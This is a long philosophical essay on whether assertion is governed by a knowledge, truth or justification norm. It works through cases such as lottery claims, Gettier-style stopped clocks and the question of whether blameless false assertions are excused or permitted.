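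Stella's remark could mislead children who took her doubts as evidence against evolution. It is less clear who would be misled by a man who says, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Douven conceded in 2006 that the knowledge norm handles such sentences better than his own norm does, though he later argued on probabilistic grounds that nobody could rationally believe them.

Lottery claims are less of a problem for him because he denies that the odds alone justify believing that a ticket has lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists his norm and Lackey's among those that permit lottery claims. If that is right, both of them have to explain why such claims sound wrong.

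### Cheese in the curry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a shifting standard with a host who has just defrosted a curry. He remembers making it for a vegan dinner more than a month ago, but he isn't absolutely sure. If his guest mildly dislikes cheese, he may reasonably say "There is no cheese in this curry." If the guest has a deadly allergy to lactose, he should not say it, even though his memory is equally good in both cases.

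On a context-sensitive justification norm, he needs more support when the guest has an allergy. Now suppose he has confused two batches and the curry is full of cheese. Because the norm doesn't require truth, his assurance to the guest who dislikes cheese was permissible even though it was false. His assurance to the allergic guest was impermissible, and would have been even if the curry had contained no cheese.

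Defenders of the knowledge norm have their own explanations. Keith DeRose thinks the standard for the word "know" shifts, so that we can truly say the host "knows" when little is at stake but not when a life is. Assertion then always requires knowledge, but the evidence needed for knowledge varies. In the case of the mixed-up batches, DeRose's view implies, unlike the justification norm, that the host broke the norm with both guests, because nobody knows a falsehood by any standard.

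John Turri suggested in 2010 that different speech acts have different standards, with conjecturing requiring less than asserting and guaranteeing requiring more. On his view, assertion always requires knowledge, and one could say that the allergic guest needs a guarantee. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* instead treats informing, giving an opinion and answering an examiner as types of assertion with different purposes and therefore different norms.

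One could also keep a single fixed standard for assertion and treat the risk to the allergic guest as a moral matter. A host who silently served the guest a curry he wasn't sure was safe would be just as reckless as one who said it was safe. His main duty concerns what he serves, and he would have that duty even if there were no norm of assertion. The example is good evidence that stakes affect what a person ought to say, but much weaker evidence that they affect the norm of assertion.

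### When a good shot misses

Something seems wrong with a false assertion even when the speaker had excellent reasons for it, and this is the hardest fact to explain on any of these views. Compare the woman whose cat has been stolen with a neighbour who gives the same answer on the same kind of evidence, but whose cat is asleep on the sofa. The neighbour's answer is better, and a justification norm cannot explain why, because both women complied with it.

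In *Truth and assertion*, Marsili sets out to explain why people criticise false assertions for being false but do not reproach a speaker who had no way of knowing that she was wrong. Factive norms seem to explain the criticism but not the leniency, while non-factive norms seem to explain the leniency but not the criticism. Marsili argues that truth is the aim of assertion, not its rule. A rule states what an act must satisfy to be permissible, and an aim states what makes the act a success. The aim of taking a penalty in football is to score, but no rule says that a player may take a penalty only if she will score. If the goalkeeper saves her shot, her team's supporters may complain that she didn't score, but she has not broken a rule.

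Truth is the aim of assertion as a practice, and a speaker need not share it. A chess player may hope only to bore her opponent, but checkmate is still the aim of chess. Likewise, a liar wants to say something false, but the lie still fails by the standard for assertions, because an assertion is supposed to fit the world. Conjectures and hypotheses also aim at truth, so Marsili does not define assertion by this aim.

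McKinnon had already used bets to draw a similar distinction between the norm of a practice and its goal. Suppose you pay $10 for a bet on a fair coin that returns $30 on heads. Your expected return is $15, so you gain $5 on average. If the coin lands tails, you have lost $10 on a good bet. Your friend pays $10 for a bet that returns only $15 on heads, so he loses $2.50 on average. If he wins, he has made money on a bad bet. For McKinnon, the woman with the stolen cat is like the gambler who bets well and loses, and the would-be liar whose house happens to contain a stray is like the gambler who bets badly and wins.

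An aim alone does not determine what a speaker may say, so Marsili's view also requires a rule. Marsili suggests that a cooperative speaker must at least try to say something true, and that trying is rational only if she has good reasons to believe what she says. *Affermazioni e verità fra regole e scopi* (Marsili 2022) develops this into an account in which the aim of truth and general principles of cooperation together produce loose standards that vary with context. The result is close to Grice's maxims of Quality.

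Marsili also offers a test for telling aims from rules. A condition is probably an aim if competent and careful people can typically try to meet it and fail, and probably a rule if they cannot. A careful footballer can try to score and miss, but a careful chess player can hardly try to move her bishop diagonally and fail. Careful speakers often try to say something true and fail, so by this test, truth is probably an aim.

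The test is less decisive than it looks. Marsili considers a basketball rule that gives a team eight seconds to move the ball into the opponents' half, which careful teams sometimes break. Marsili argues that these teams put winning first, because a team that cared most about the rule could always attempt a risky pass or give up the ball. Speakers have a similar option. The woman could have said "I think I have a cat at home", and a person who cared above all about avoiding falsehood would hedge like this constantly. If giving up the ball is a way to obey the basketball rule, hedging is a way to obey the truth norm, and the test no longer supports treating truth as an aim rather than a rule.

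Marsili also suspects that rules generally exempt accidental violations, since punishing accidents would be unfair, and notes that the 2016 football rulebook prohibited only deliberate handling of the ball. But since 2019 the laws of football have also disallowed goals scored accidentally with a hand.

Turri objected in 2020 that factive norms can explain both parts of the puzzle without an extra hypothesis about aims, which could only make the whole theory less likely to be true. Marsili replied that each side makes one assumption about truth, either that it is the rule or that it is the aim. This slightly undercounts Marsili's assumptions, since he needs both an aim and a separate rule. But simplicity does not settle the dispute, because Turri's side also has to explain why people do not reproach someone who has broken the rule.

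Marsili has, to some extent, conceded a factive standard under another name, since on this view every false assertion falls short in one respect, however good the speaker's reasons. Some philosophers have approached the same position starting from the knowledge norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, Neil Mehta proposed that the knowledge norm states what makes an assertion successful, not what makes it permissible. Turri himself once held that asserting well requires knowledge, while rational belief is enough for permission, though he later gave this up.

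There is still a real disagreement about which assertions are permitted. If assertion aims at truth but is governed by a justification norm, the would-be liar's claim about the cat is forbidden even though it is true, and the woman's answer is allowed even though it is false. A truth norm would allow the would-be liar's claim and forbid the woman's answer. Most people find the justification norm's verdicts more natural.

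A defender of a factive norm therefore has to say what the woman did wrong besides asserting something false. Williamson compares breaking the knowledge norm to cheating at a game. But *Assertion and Its Many Norms* points out that he applies the word "cheating" to people who knowingly assert a falsehood or who know that they lack the required knowledge, and that nobody cheats without realising it. The woman thought she knew where her cat was. If the only complaint against her is that the cat was not there, the view that assertion aims at truth explains it as well as a rule requiring truth does.

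## Is a claim proper if it is true only by luck?

Some philosophers hold that an assertion must be true but that the speaker need not know it is. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, defended a general norm that assertions be true, and argued that this norm, together with the principles that govern all conversation, explains the evidence better than the knowledge norm does. Whiting, in *Stick to the Facts*, holds that an assertion need only be true to be permissible as an assertion. On both views, as on the knowledge norm, the woman should not have said she had a cat at home. But a speaker who is right only by luck, such as the would-be liar whose house contains a stray, satisfies the truth norm and violates the knowledge norm.

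It is not clear whether Weiner also thinks truth is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes that view to him, but Whiting attributes to him only the weaker claim that an assertion must at least be true. Under the weaker claim, the would-be liar's assertion could still be wrong for another reason.

### Aubrey and the French

Weiner's main argument against the knowledge norm concerns predictions. *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions* (Benton 2012) retells his example. Captain Jack Aubrey, who has long experience of fighting the French navy, has spent the day watching ships manoeuvre off Mauritius. He says, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." Even if he turns out to be right, he does not know this, as he would if a spy had intercepted the French orders. Yet it seems perfectly proper for an experienced captain to say it. Weiner makes the same point with a claim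 about the past, in which Sherlock Holmes looks round a crime scene and announces, correctly but on a hunch, that the crime is the work of Professor Moriarty.

Benton replies that the usual signs of a knowledge requirement are all present. Aubrey cannot add "but I don't know that they will" without sounding absurd, and Pullings may ask him how he knows. Weiner accepts that the question is fair. He has Aubrey answer that he doesn't know, since nobody has intercepted the orders, but that he predicts they will. Benton points out that Aubrey has retreated from a flat claim to a hedged one, as we would expect if the flat claim required knowledge. Benton thinks the original remark seems acceptable only because a captain at war has to say something before anyone can know.

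Lee (2017) gives a similar reply about Holmes in *Knowledge Is (Still) the Norm of Assertion*. People who learned that Holmes had only a hunch might feel cheated, and could reasonably tell him he should have said he *thought* it was Moriarty.

Alternatively, predicting may be a separate act with its own standard. Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, suggest that norms distinguish prediction from other speech acts and that these norms are connected to the standards for expecting something. Aubrey's prediction could then be proper even if it would be improper as an assertion. But this is hard to reconcile with Benton's earlier reply, because if a prediction requires only a reasonable expectation, adding "but I don't know that they will" should be harmless.

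Even if Weiner is right about Aubrey, the example does not show that assertions must be true. Suppose the French attack at four o'clock. Aubrey's prediction was false, but it is not obvious that he should have kept it to himself. A justification norm permits what he said whether or not the French wait, so the example supports that norm at least as well as it supports Weiner's.

### Where does the demand for evidence come from?

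A rule that required only truth would permit a wild guess that happened to be right. Defenders of the truth norm reply that a rule requiring truth also requires evidence. They rely on a general principle from Williamson, who himself rejects the truth norm: if you should do something only when a condition holds, you should do it only when you have evidence that the condition holds. For example, you should not bury the living, so you should not bury a man without evidence that he is dead. Likewise, if you should assert only truths, you should assert only what you have evidence for.

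Keith DeRose distinguishes primary from secondary propriety. An act has primary propriety if it complies with the rule, and secondary propriety if the person reasonably thinks it does. A lucky guess has primary but not secondary propriety.

Williamson used this derivation to argue against the truth norm. If you tell a friend that their lottery ticket has lost, based only on the odds, and it has in fact lost, you satisfy both the truth norm and the demand for evidence derived from it. Many philosophers still think you should not say it.

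Weiner explains what is wrong by appealing to Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. Whiting sets out the explanation as follows.

1. Your friend already knows that the odds are against him. Telling him that his ticket has lost would be pointless unless you had inside information, so you suggest that you have some, and the suggestion is false.
2. If you cancel the suggestion by adding that you have no inside information, you are telling him something he did not need to hear.
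3. If he seems unaware of the odds, he will still expect you to have the usual kind of evidence, which is the kind that gives knowledge. If you were relying only on the odds, you should have said that his ticket had almost certainly lost.

The same approach is meant to explain why "Dogs bark, but I don't know that dogs bark" sounds wrong. In the first half, the speaker suggests that they have the kind of evidence that gives knowledge, and in the second half they deny it.

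Whiting wants the truth norm to succeed but thinks this defence of it fails. Suppose you know that the lottery balls are weighted against your friend's ticket, so it is even less likely to have won than he realises. You do have inside information, and nothing you suggest is false, but it still sounds wrong to say flatly that the ticket has lost.

The explanation of Moore's sentence also seems to predict the opposite of what we find. If a referee writes that Jones has nice handwriting, readers will infer that Jones is a poor philosopher. The referee can prevent this by adding that he doesn't mean to imply it, and nobody finds the addition absurd. If "Dogs bark" merely suggested that the speaker knew it, adding "but I don't know that dogs bark" should work the same way. Instead, the addition makes the sentence absurd.

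### A permission one does not have

Whiting's own defence of the truth norm begins by distinguishing between there being a reason to do something and a person having that reason. If a good film is showing, there is a reason for Hayley to go to the cinema, but she does not have that reason until she hears about the film, because she cannot act on it before then. Whiting applies the same distinction to permissions. If it is raining, there is a permission for anyone to say so, but a speaker *has* this permission, in the sense of being able to act on it, only if she knows that it is raining.

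Whiting argues that a person must know a fact to act on it. In Whiting's example, Pip has seen some play food that looks like chocolate in a cupboard. Unknown to him, there is real chocolate hidden at the back. If Pip opens the cupboard, he does so because he thinks it contains chocolate. It seems wrong to say that he opens it because it does contain chocolate, even though his belief is justified and true.

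This accounts for much of the evidence for the knowledge norm. Someone who asks "How do you know?" is asking whether the speaker has a permission that may well exist. If your friend's lottery ticket has lost, permission to say so exists, but you do not have it, because you cannot know the result from the odds. Nobody could have permission to say Moore's sentence, because nobody could know it was true.

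Whiting also uses the distinction to argue against the knowledge norm. If a speaker's knowledge is what permits her to assert something, then by the same principle she has that permission only if she knows that she knows it. But it would be excessive to ask a man who says that the bank is closed whether he knows that he knows it.

A defender of the knowledge norm can refuse to extend the principle about reasons to permissions, and Whiting admits that he assumes the principle rather than proving it. His view also comes close to the one he rejects, because if one should never do something without having permission to do it, in his sense, the truth norm implies that one should assert only what one knows. Whiting avoids this by denying that general requirement. He must then say that someone who correctly announces that a lottery ticket has lost is permitted to do so, even though she does not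 have the permission. But people who object to the announcement usually mean that she should not have made it.

### "This assertion is improper"

Pelling (2013), in *Paradox and the Knowledge Account of Assertion*, reports an earlier argument that the truth norm leads to a paradox when someone says, "This assertion is improper." Under the truth norm, an assertion is proper if it is true and improper if it is false. If the speaker's claim is true, the assertion is improper, as the speaker says, but also proper, because it is true. If the claim is false, the assertion is not improper, but also improper, because it is false.

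The paradox affects Whiting's norm, on which truth is enough to make an assertion proper. Someone who holds only that assertions must be true can say that the assertion in the paradox is true but improper for another reason.

Pelling argues that the knowledge norm also has a paradox, though of a different kind. Suppose that an assertion is proper exactly when the speaker knows it to be true. If "This assertion is improper" were proper, the speaker would know that it was improper, so it would be improper. It must therefore be improper. But a speaker who has followed this reasoning seems to know that it is improper, which would make her assertion proper. So the puzzle gives us little reason to prefer the knowledge norm to the truth norm.

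### The liar who gets it right

A more damaging objection to the truth norm concerns ordinary honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what the woman with the stolen cat should have said when her friend asked about pets. The truth norm permitted her to say that she had no cat at home, even though she had no reason to believe this and would have been trying to deceive her friend by saying it. It forbade the honest answer, that she had a cat at home. The knowledge norm also forbids the honest answer, but at least it does not permit the dishonest one.

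Defenders of the truth norm usually reply that it is not the only standard for assertion. In DeRose's terms, the dishonest answer would have had primary but not secondary propriety, and the honest answer had secondary but not primary propriety. Whiting can add that the theft created a permission to say that there was no cat at home, but that the woman did not have that permission because she did not know about the theft. She had good evidence for her actual answer, so she met the further requirement that one can derive from the truth norm.

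This reply gives the right verdicts, but the truth norm contributes little to them. To know whom to trust, whom to blame or which answer the woman should have chosen on her evidence, we have to consult the demand for evidence, which is in effect a justification norm. The defender can answer that the same is true of the rule against burying the living. If a doctor mistakenly certifies a living man as dead, the undertaker has excellent evidence that he is dead, but it is still wrong that the man is buried. The comparison is fair, but the burial is so bad because of what happens to the man. If false assertions are like this, we should look for the wrong in what happens to the hearer.

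Some false statements seem harmless. Jennifer Lackey, whom Lee quotes, imagines telling someone that she is 5 feet 4 inches tall when she is half an inch shorter. The truth norm forbids this answer, although it seems perfectly proper. Lee replies that rounding is convenient, and that convenience can outweigh the norm without changing it. A woman who had rounded up her height would readily admit that her answer was, strictly speaking, incorrect. The woman with the stolen cat was not speaking loosely, so this reply does not help explain why her answer seems proper.

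### The stopped clock

The speaker in a Gettier case is also right by luck, but unlike the would-be liar, he has good reasons for what he says. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much like June's station clock, you correctly tell someone that it is 4.35, but you read the time from a café clock that stopped several days ago.

In Gettier's story of the job and the ten coins, Smith's first premise, that Jones will get the job, is warranted but false. His second premise, that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, is true. His conclusion, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, is true only by luck.

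Smith is justified in believing the conclusion because he validly deduced it from premises he is justified in believing. The false premise does not make the conclusion false, because the conclusion does not specify who will get the job. But since that premise is false, the facts that make the conclusion true have nothing to do with Smith's reasons for believing it.

Philosophers disagree about whether Smith may assert the conclusion. Lee thinks he should not, because something is objectively wrong with his assertion even though he is not to blame for it. Those who find the answer "4.35" perfectly proper will presumably find Smith's assertion perfectly proper too.

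Each possible pair of verdicts on Smith's false premise and his luckily true conclusion follows from some norm. The knowledge norm forbids asserting either, and the justification norm permits asserting both. The truth norm forbids only the premise, while E. J. Coffman's "would-be knowledge" norm forbids only the conclusion.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coffman's norm requires justification strong enough for knowledge and excludes Gettier cases, but it permits a false claim that the speaker would have known if it had been true. Smith may therefore say that Jones will get the job, since he would have known this if the company had hired Jones, but he may not say that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The norm fits with Coffman's earlier paper, *Two claims about epistemic propriety* (2011), which argued that being justified in believing something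 is not enough to warrant asserting it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Turri's *Objections and Replies* both list Coffman among the philosophers who think that assertions in Gettier cases are proper, which is hard to reconcile with the Internet Encyclopedia's description of his norm.

Strangely, the norm allows Smith to assert both of his premises but not the conclusion that obviously follows from them. None of the other three norms has this result. If the premises are true, so is the conclusion, and someone who knows or justifiably believes the premises can come to know or justifiably believe the conclusion by deducing it.

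Coffman's norm also treats some equally careful mistakes differently. If the woman's claim about her cat had been true, that would most likely have been because the thieves had stayed away, and her claim would then have been knowledge. June, however, read 5.30 from a stopped station clock when the time was 4.18. If the time had been 5.30, the clock would still have been stopped, and she would have been right only by luck. So the norm seems to permit the woman's answer but not June's, although both had good reasons and no hint that anything was wrong.

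### Speaker and hearer

Suppose two customers read the stopped clock in the café, one at 4.35 and the other at 4.55, and both tell a friend that it is 4.35. They have the same evidence, take the same care and are equally confident. They differ only in when they happened to look. The truth norm permits the first assertion and forbids the second, which seems arbitrary if a norm of assertion is supposed to guide speakers. The justification norm permits both and the knowledge norm forbids both, so neither norm's verdict depends on when the customer looked.

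But the friends are not in the same position. Suppose each has a train to catch at five o'clock. The one who hears "4.35" at 4.35 has plenty of time and knows how quickly to walk, or at least has a true belief about it. The one who hears "4.35" at 4.55 strolls to the station and misses the train.

Lee describes this difference using a model of conversation adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. At any point, the people in a conversation take some things for granted, rule others out and leave the rest open. When they accept an assertion, they begin to take it for granted, along with whatever follows from it, and rule out anything that conflicts with it. The second friend rules out the possibility that it is 4.55 and concludes that he has twenty-five minutes left. Only a true assertion improves the hearer's picture of the world. Lee also notes that a speaker has reason to take her claim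 back if she learns that it was false, but not if she learns that it was true by luck. John MacFarlane's version of the truth norm adds a rule that speakers must retract what turns out to be false.

Whiting thinks that such considerations favour a rule requiring truth over one requiring knowledge. False beliefs frustrate people's plans, which explains why a rule would forbid false assertions. It is harder to see why a rule would forbid true assertions merely because the speaker does not know them to be true, since a true belief is not a bad thing to give someone, even if knowledge would be better.

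But a lucky truth can be as useless as a falsehood. In one of Turri's examples, Geno's mother needs metric wrenches, and her old metric set is missing. Geno buys new wrenches and puts them in the garage without noticing that they are Imperial. Unknown to anyone, the old set is also in the garage, under scrap metal in a garbage can where nobody will find it. If Geno tells his mother that there are metric wrenches in the garage, he is right, but she will come back with the wrong ones.

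In another of Turri's examples, Sarah is driving through an area where a film crew has put up many fake barns, and she happens to look at the only real barn. Many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, because she could so easily have been looking at a fake. Yet if she says "That's a barn", her passengers will look at a real barn and learn nothing misleading about it. Turri objects to grouping such different examples as "Gettier cases", and thinks that Sarah does know. If he is right, the knowledge norm permits what she says. The contrast with Geno shows that we cannot tell how well an assertion serves its hearer from its truth alone.

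Some philosophers have therefore proposed norms that refer to the hearer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, García-Carpintero proposed in 2004 that a person should assert something only if doing so puts the audience in a position to know it. He thinks an advantage of this norm is that it brings out the social function of language. In *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, he also repeats Williamson's objection that a truth norm is too general to explain what is special about assertion, since conjecturing, reminding and swearing also require truth. Pelling (2013), in *Assertion and the provision of knowledge*, defends the related view that an assertion is proper only if it is fit to give a hearer knowledge.

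Hearer-centred norms forbid the answer about the stolen cat, the answer read from the stopped clock and the attempted lie that happens to be true, because none of them would give a hearer knowledge. The knowledge norm also forbids all three, but the two kinds of norm can differ on other cases. Stella, the teacher who does not believe in evolution, does not know what she tells her class, so the knowledge norm forbids her lesson. A hearer-centred norm permits it if her pupils can learn about evolution from her.

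There can also be disagreement in the other direction. Suppose a woman knows that her cat is at home and tells her friend so, but the friend cannot come to know it just from her word because someone has convinced the friend that she is a habitual liar. On García-Carpintero's wording, she seems to break the norm because of a rumour she may never have heard. Pelling's wording gives her a better defence, since her assertion may be fit to give a hearer knowledge even if this friend cannot gain it from her.

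## Did the speaker do something permissible, or is she only excused?

Defenders of factive norms usually say that the woman with the stolen cat broke the rule of assertion but has an excuse. In their view, people who feel that her answer was fine notice that she is blameless and mistakenly conclude that her answer was permissible.

People often break rules without being to blame. In *No Need for Excuses*, Schechter (2017) describes a man who promises to collect a friend from the airport, but his car breaks down on the way through no fault of his own. He has broken his promise, but he has an excuse. Schechter accepts the distinction between following a rule and having an excuse for breaking it, but denies that it explains the cases that pose a problem for the knowledge norm.

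### Primary and secondary propriety

In 2002, Keith DeRose used his two kinds of propriety to defend the knowledge norm against such cases. Under that norm, the woman's answer has only secondary propriety, because she reasonably believed she knew where her cat was but did not know. DeRose did not call this an excuse, but Schechter thinks the difference is only in terminology.

Williamson had defended a similar view in 2000. In his example, he looks outside on a winter's day and says that there is snow, but he is seeing white foam that a film crew put down and that looks exactly like snow. His assertion breaks the knowledge norm, but it is reasonable because he has every reason to think he knows. An assertion can therefore be reasonable without being permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the assertion's reasonableness follows from general facts about rationality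 and not from the knowledge norm, whereas it follows directly from a justification norm.

Mikkel Gerken argued that DeRose's account leaves out some blameless people. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* illustrates his point with a small child who mistakes a realistic fake for an apple. If she is too young to have the concept of knowledge, she cannot believe that she knows there is an apple on the table. So she lacks secondary propriety on DeRose's account, although nobody would criticise her.

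One could instead require only that her evidence would support the belief that she knows, even if she cannot form that belief. Schechter finds this plausible. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* sides with Gerken, because an excuse usually gives a person some credit, and the child deserves none merely for having such evidence.

### Williamson's three norms

Williamson's later paper "Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios" gives an account of excuses that does not depend on what people believe about their own knowledge. He holds that a norm typically generates two more. For promises, the three norms are as follows.

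1. The primary norm: keep your promises.
2. The secondary norm: be the sort of person who keeps promises.
3. The tertiary norm: in any situation, do what that sort of person would do.

Someone who breaks the primary norm often has an excuse if she complies with the tertiary norm, and a better one if she also complies with the secondary norm. If the primary norm for assertion is the knowledge norm, the woman broke it. But she complied with the secondary norm, because she is disposed to assert only what she knows, and with the tertiary norm, because someone with that disposition would have said that she had a cat at home. A habitual gossip who gave the same answer on the same evidence would have a weaker excuse, because she would comply only with the tertiary norm. Even the small child can comply with the tertiary norm, because she doesn't need the concept of knowledge to do what a careful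 person would do.

Williamson gives the derived norms less authority than the norm they come from. A person with no disposition to obey the law commits no offence if, by accident, he never breaks it. Likewise, complying with the derived norms gives someone an excuse but not a justification.

Williamson supported this last step with cases in which a belief complies with the tertiary norm but seems unjustified. In *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Dykstra replies that these beliefs do not comply with the norm once we state it carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that complying with it justifies a belief.

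The account also doesn't establish which norm is primary. If we take the justification norm as primary, the woman complied with all three norms and needs no excuse. Williamson has shown how a factive norm could be correct even though the woman's answer seems fine, but this is not evidence that the norm is factive.

### Can a false belief be justified?

Some philosophers think that even the woman's belief was not justified. Jonathan Sutton, Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn have defended different forms of this view. In the most demanding form, a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. Williamson holds that a justified belief is one that complies with the norm of belief, which is to believe only what one knows. In a weaker form, a justified belief must be true but need not be knowledge.

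If either form is right, Gettier was wrong to assume that a person can be justified in believing a falsehood. The justification norm of assertion would also forbid all false assertions, including the woman's answer. To permit her answer, the norm's supporters would have to restate it in terms of what is reasonable to believe.

The main objection comes from Stewart Cohen, who in 1984 imagined people whom a demon deceives about everything around them. Their experiences are just like ours, and they have the same reasons for their beliefs as we have for ours. It seems wrong to say that our beliefs are justified and theirs are not.

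In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn agrees that there is something good about the deceived people's beliefs, but thinks they are rational rather than justified. Being rational is a matter of responding well to how things appear, while being justified also requires complying with the norms that apply.

Littlejohn argues that treating the two as the same leads to a contradiction. A medical example shows how his argument works.

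1. A nurse must give a patient a drug if he has a certain infection, and must not give it if he doesn't.
2. He has the infection, but excellent tests wrongly indicate that he does not.
3. It is therefore rational for the nurse to believe that she must not give him the drug.
4. If rational mistakes justify what people do, she is justified in withholding it.
5. But she must give it, because he has the infection, so she is not justified in withholding it.

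One could keep step 4 and avoid the contradiction only by denying that the rule in step 1 is a genuine norm, on the grounds that a person can be rationally mistaken about whether it applies. Littlejohn points out that this reasoning would eliminate most norms, including the norm of keeping promises, so he rejects step 4 and says that the nurse has an excuse.

This is a good argument that rational people can break rules, but it does not show that the woman broke the rule for belief or assertion. A rule about infections depends on the state of the patient's body because the drug acts on it. It would take a separate argument to show that a rule of assertion depends on where the cat is, and Littlejohn himself says that intuitions about blameless mistakes cannot supply one.

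### Could excuses save any rule?

*Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion* (Kelp and Simion 2017) defends the knowledge norm with an example from the card game Uno. A player must call "Uno" when she plays her second-to-last card. If she keeps quiet, she breaks this rule, but she is blameless if she does so because she has never heard of it, because a guru has brainwashed her into silence, or because someone will otherwise kill her neighbour.

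Ignorance and lack of control excuse only if they are themselves blameless. A player who promised to read the rules but didn't bother has no excuse for breaking them. Similarly, the woman would lose her excuse if she had ignored a message from her neighbour about a break-in.

The Uno example shows that we cannot infer that a person followed a rule just because she is blameless. Critics of the knowledge norm had relied on something like this inference. Igor Douven argued that breaking a rule typically makes someone blameworthy, so the norm wrongly implies that careful speakers deserve blame. Kelp and Simion reply that criticism and blame have different purposes. Pointing out even a blameless player's mistake is useful because others may be learning the game by watching her.

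Critics have two complaints about this kind of defence. Lackey and others object that DeRose's distinction multiplies kinds of propriety without need. If a speaker may reasonably say something whenever she reasonably thinks she knows it, it would be simpler to make that the norm. Gerken objects that excuses are "very generic ways of immunizing proposed norms". If a norm's defender can always say that the speaker broke the norm but has an excuse, no counterexample can count against it.

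Kelp and Simion answer Gerken by stating general conditions for blamelessness, which apply to card games as much as to assertions. But someone could still use these conditions to defend some very bad norms. Suppose someone proposes that nobody may assert anything while a volcano is erupting. People make assertions during eruptions every day and no one blames them, but the proposer can explain this by saying that they are blamelessly ignorant of the rule.

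A second part of Kelp and Simion's argument deals with such invented rules. A person who breaks a real rule cannot brush off criticism with "So what?" An Uno player can't say this when someone points out that she failed to call "Uno". She can say it if someone complains that she failed to call "Duo" with two cards left, because no rule requires that. "So what?" is also a good reply to "You said that during an eruption!", but a poor reply to "That's false! What you are seeing is just foam."

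This test shows that truth matters in assertion, but not that it is required. If supporters complained to Marsili's footballer about her missed penalty, "So what?" would be just as poor a reply, although she broke no rule. The view that assertion aims at truth therefore explains the exchange about the foam equally well.

Kelp and Simion also apply the test to the traveller who happens to see the only real barn among many fakes and says it is a barn. They think that if someone tells her "You don't know that!", she can't reply "So what?" If they are right, this case supports the knowledge norm over both the truth norm and Marsili's view, since her assertion is true. But she could reasonably reply that it was a barn all the same, which is close to saying "So what?"

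### Apology and approval

Jessica Brown and Jonathan Kvanvig argue that speakers who make blameless mistakes owe no apology, which suggests that they broke no norm. Schechter answers that an apology is typically unnecessary when someone has a good excuse. Kelp and Simion think that "I'm sorry. I didn't know that" would be entirely appropriate from the man who mistook foam for snow, and they count this in favour of the knowledge norm. But people also say they are sorry about misfortunes they did not cause, so apologies are weak evidence for either side.

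Another objection is that an excuse seems too little for someone who did as well as the woman did. Someone who has been drugged or brainwashed is also blameless for his false beliefs, but we do not admire how he formed them. The woman answered a question honestly, from years of experience. Madison, in *On Justifications and Excuses*, criticises the use of excuses to answer Cohen, and Littlejohn quotes an earlier remark of Madison's that "mere blamelessness" cannot account for the positive standing of a deceived person's beliefs. Robert Audi likewise compares a person misled by a vivid hallucination to a surgeon who skilfully does everything we can expect of her but loses the patient, and we approve of what that surgeon did.

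Littlejohn replies that the objection treats all blameless people alike. Following P. F. Strawson, he distinguishes excuses from exemptions. Small children and people with seriously impaired capacities are exempt because we do not hold them responsible in the ordinary way. Excuses are for people whose capacities are intact, and Littlejohn thinks such a person deserves one only if she used those capacities excellently, so we should expect to approve of the people we excuse. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction* develops a similar idea, that an epistemic excuse depends on the person's exercise of a cognitive ability.

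Littlejohn's requirement is too strict for excuses in general. Williamson mentions being distraught with grief as an excuse, and a grieving man may have an excuse for snapping at a friend even if he didn't use his capacities excellently. But Littlejohn needs only the weaker claim that some excuses involve approval, and Audi's example of a surgeon we approve of even though her operation failed supports that claim.

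### Should she have said it?

Schechter thinks most of these objections are inconclusive. He objects instead that an excuse can explain why someone is blameless, but not why she ought to have done what she did. In his version of the stopped-clock case, Jones glances at a trusted clock that reads 2.05 and is correct only by chance. If someone asks him the time, Jones ought to say it is 2.05, and we could criticise him for refusing without a reason.

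A defender of the knowledge norm might say that politeness required Jones to answer. Schechter replies that "I'm very sorry, I cannot help" would have been just as polite. Politeness also doesn't explain why Jones ought to tell the time to a stranger who is frantically looking for a clock but hasn't asked him. A general duty to be helpful is a better explanation, but Schechter warns that it might also explain the evidence for the knowledge norm, which would make that norm unnecessary.

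Schechter then considers whether Williamson's three norms could explain what Jones ought to do. Under the tertiary norm and a duty to help, Jones should say that it is 2.05, because a helpful person who asserts only what she knows would say it. But Williamson himself considers this norm weaker than the primary one, and Schechter thinks Jones has just as strong a reason to answer as he would if the clock were working.

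In another of Schechter's examples, passers-by ask Smith, who knows his neighbourhood well, for the fastest way to Thayer Street on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each time, he sends them along Benefit Street. On Tuesday, unknown to him, a water main problem has closed Benefit Street, so his answer that day is false. Schechter holds that Smith ought to give the same directions on all three days, and that withholding them would be equally bad on each.

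This reasoning, though plausible, would also undermine rules that nobody doubts. The undertaker with a death certificate for a living man ought, given his evidence, to go ahead with the funeral, just as he ought to when the man is dead. There is still a rule against burying the living, because what a person ought to do given his evidence can differ from what he ought to do given the facts. A factive theorist can draw the same distinction for Smith, whose evidence on Tuesday supported giving the directions although the facts did not.

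This answer is again open to the complaint about multiplying kinds of propriety, since it gives "ought" two senses. We have an obvious reason to accept both senses in the burial case, because a man dies if the certificate is wrong, but it is less obvious that we need a second sense for a remark about a cat.

### Intuitions without labels

Peter Pagin has raised a worry for both sides of this dispute. Philosophers test norms against their intuitions about which assertions are proper. If assertions can be proper in more than one way, the intuition that the woman's answer was proper may concern either primary or secondary propriety, and we cannot tell which from the intuition alone. A defender of the justification norm will say it concerns primary propriety and a defender of the truth norm will say secondary, so they can agree about every case and still disagree about the norm.

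The problem remains even if we give up DeRose's distinction. Kvanvig points out that people usually judge whether an assertion was appropriate overall, as they may have done with Stella's lesson. The woman's answer might seem appropriate because it was friendly and honest, whether or not it complied with a norm of assertion. The same worry applies to intuitions that someone should not have said something, including the intuitions about lottery tickets that philosophers cite in support of the knowledge norm.

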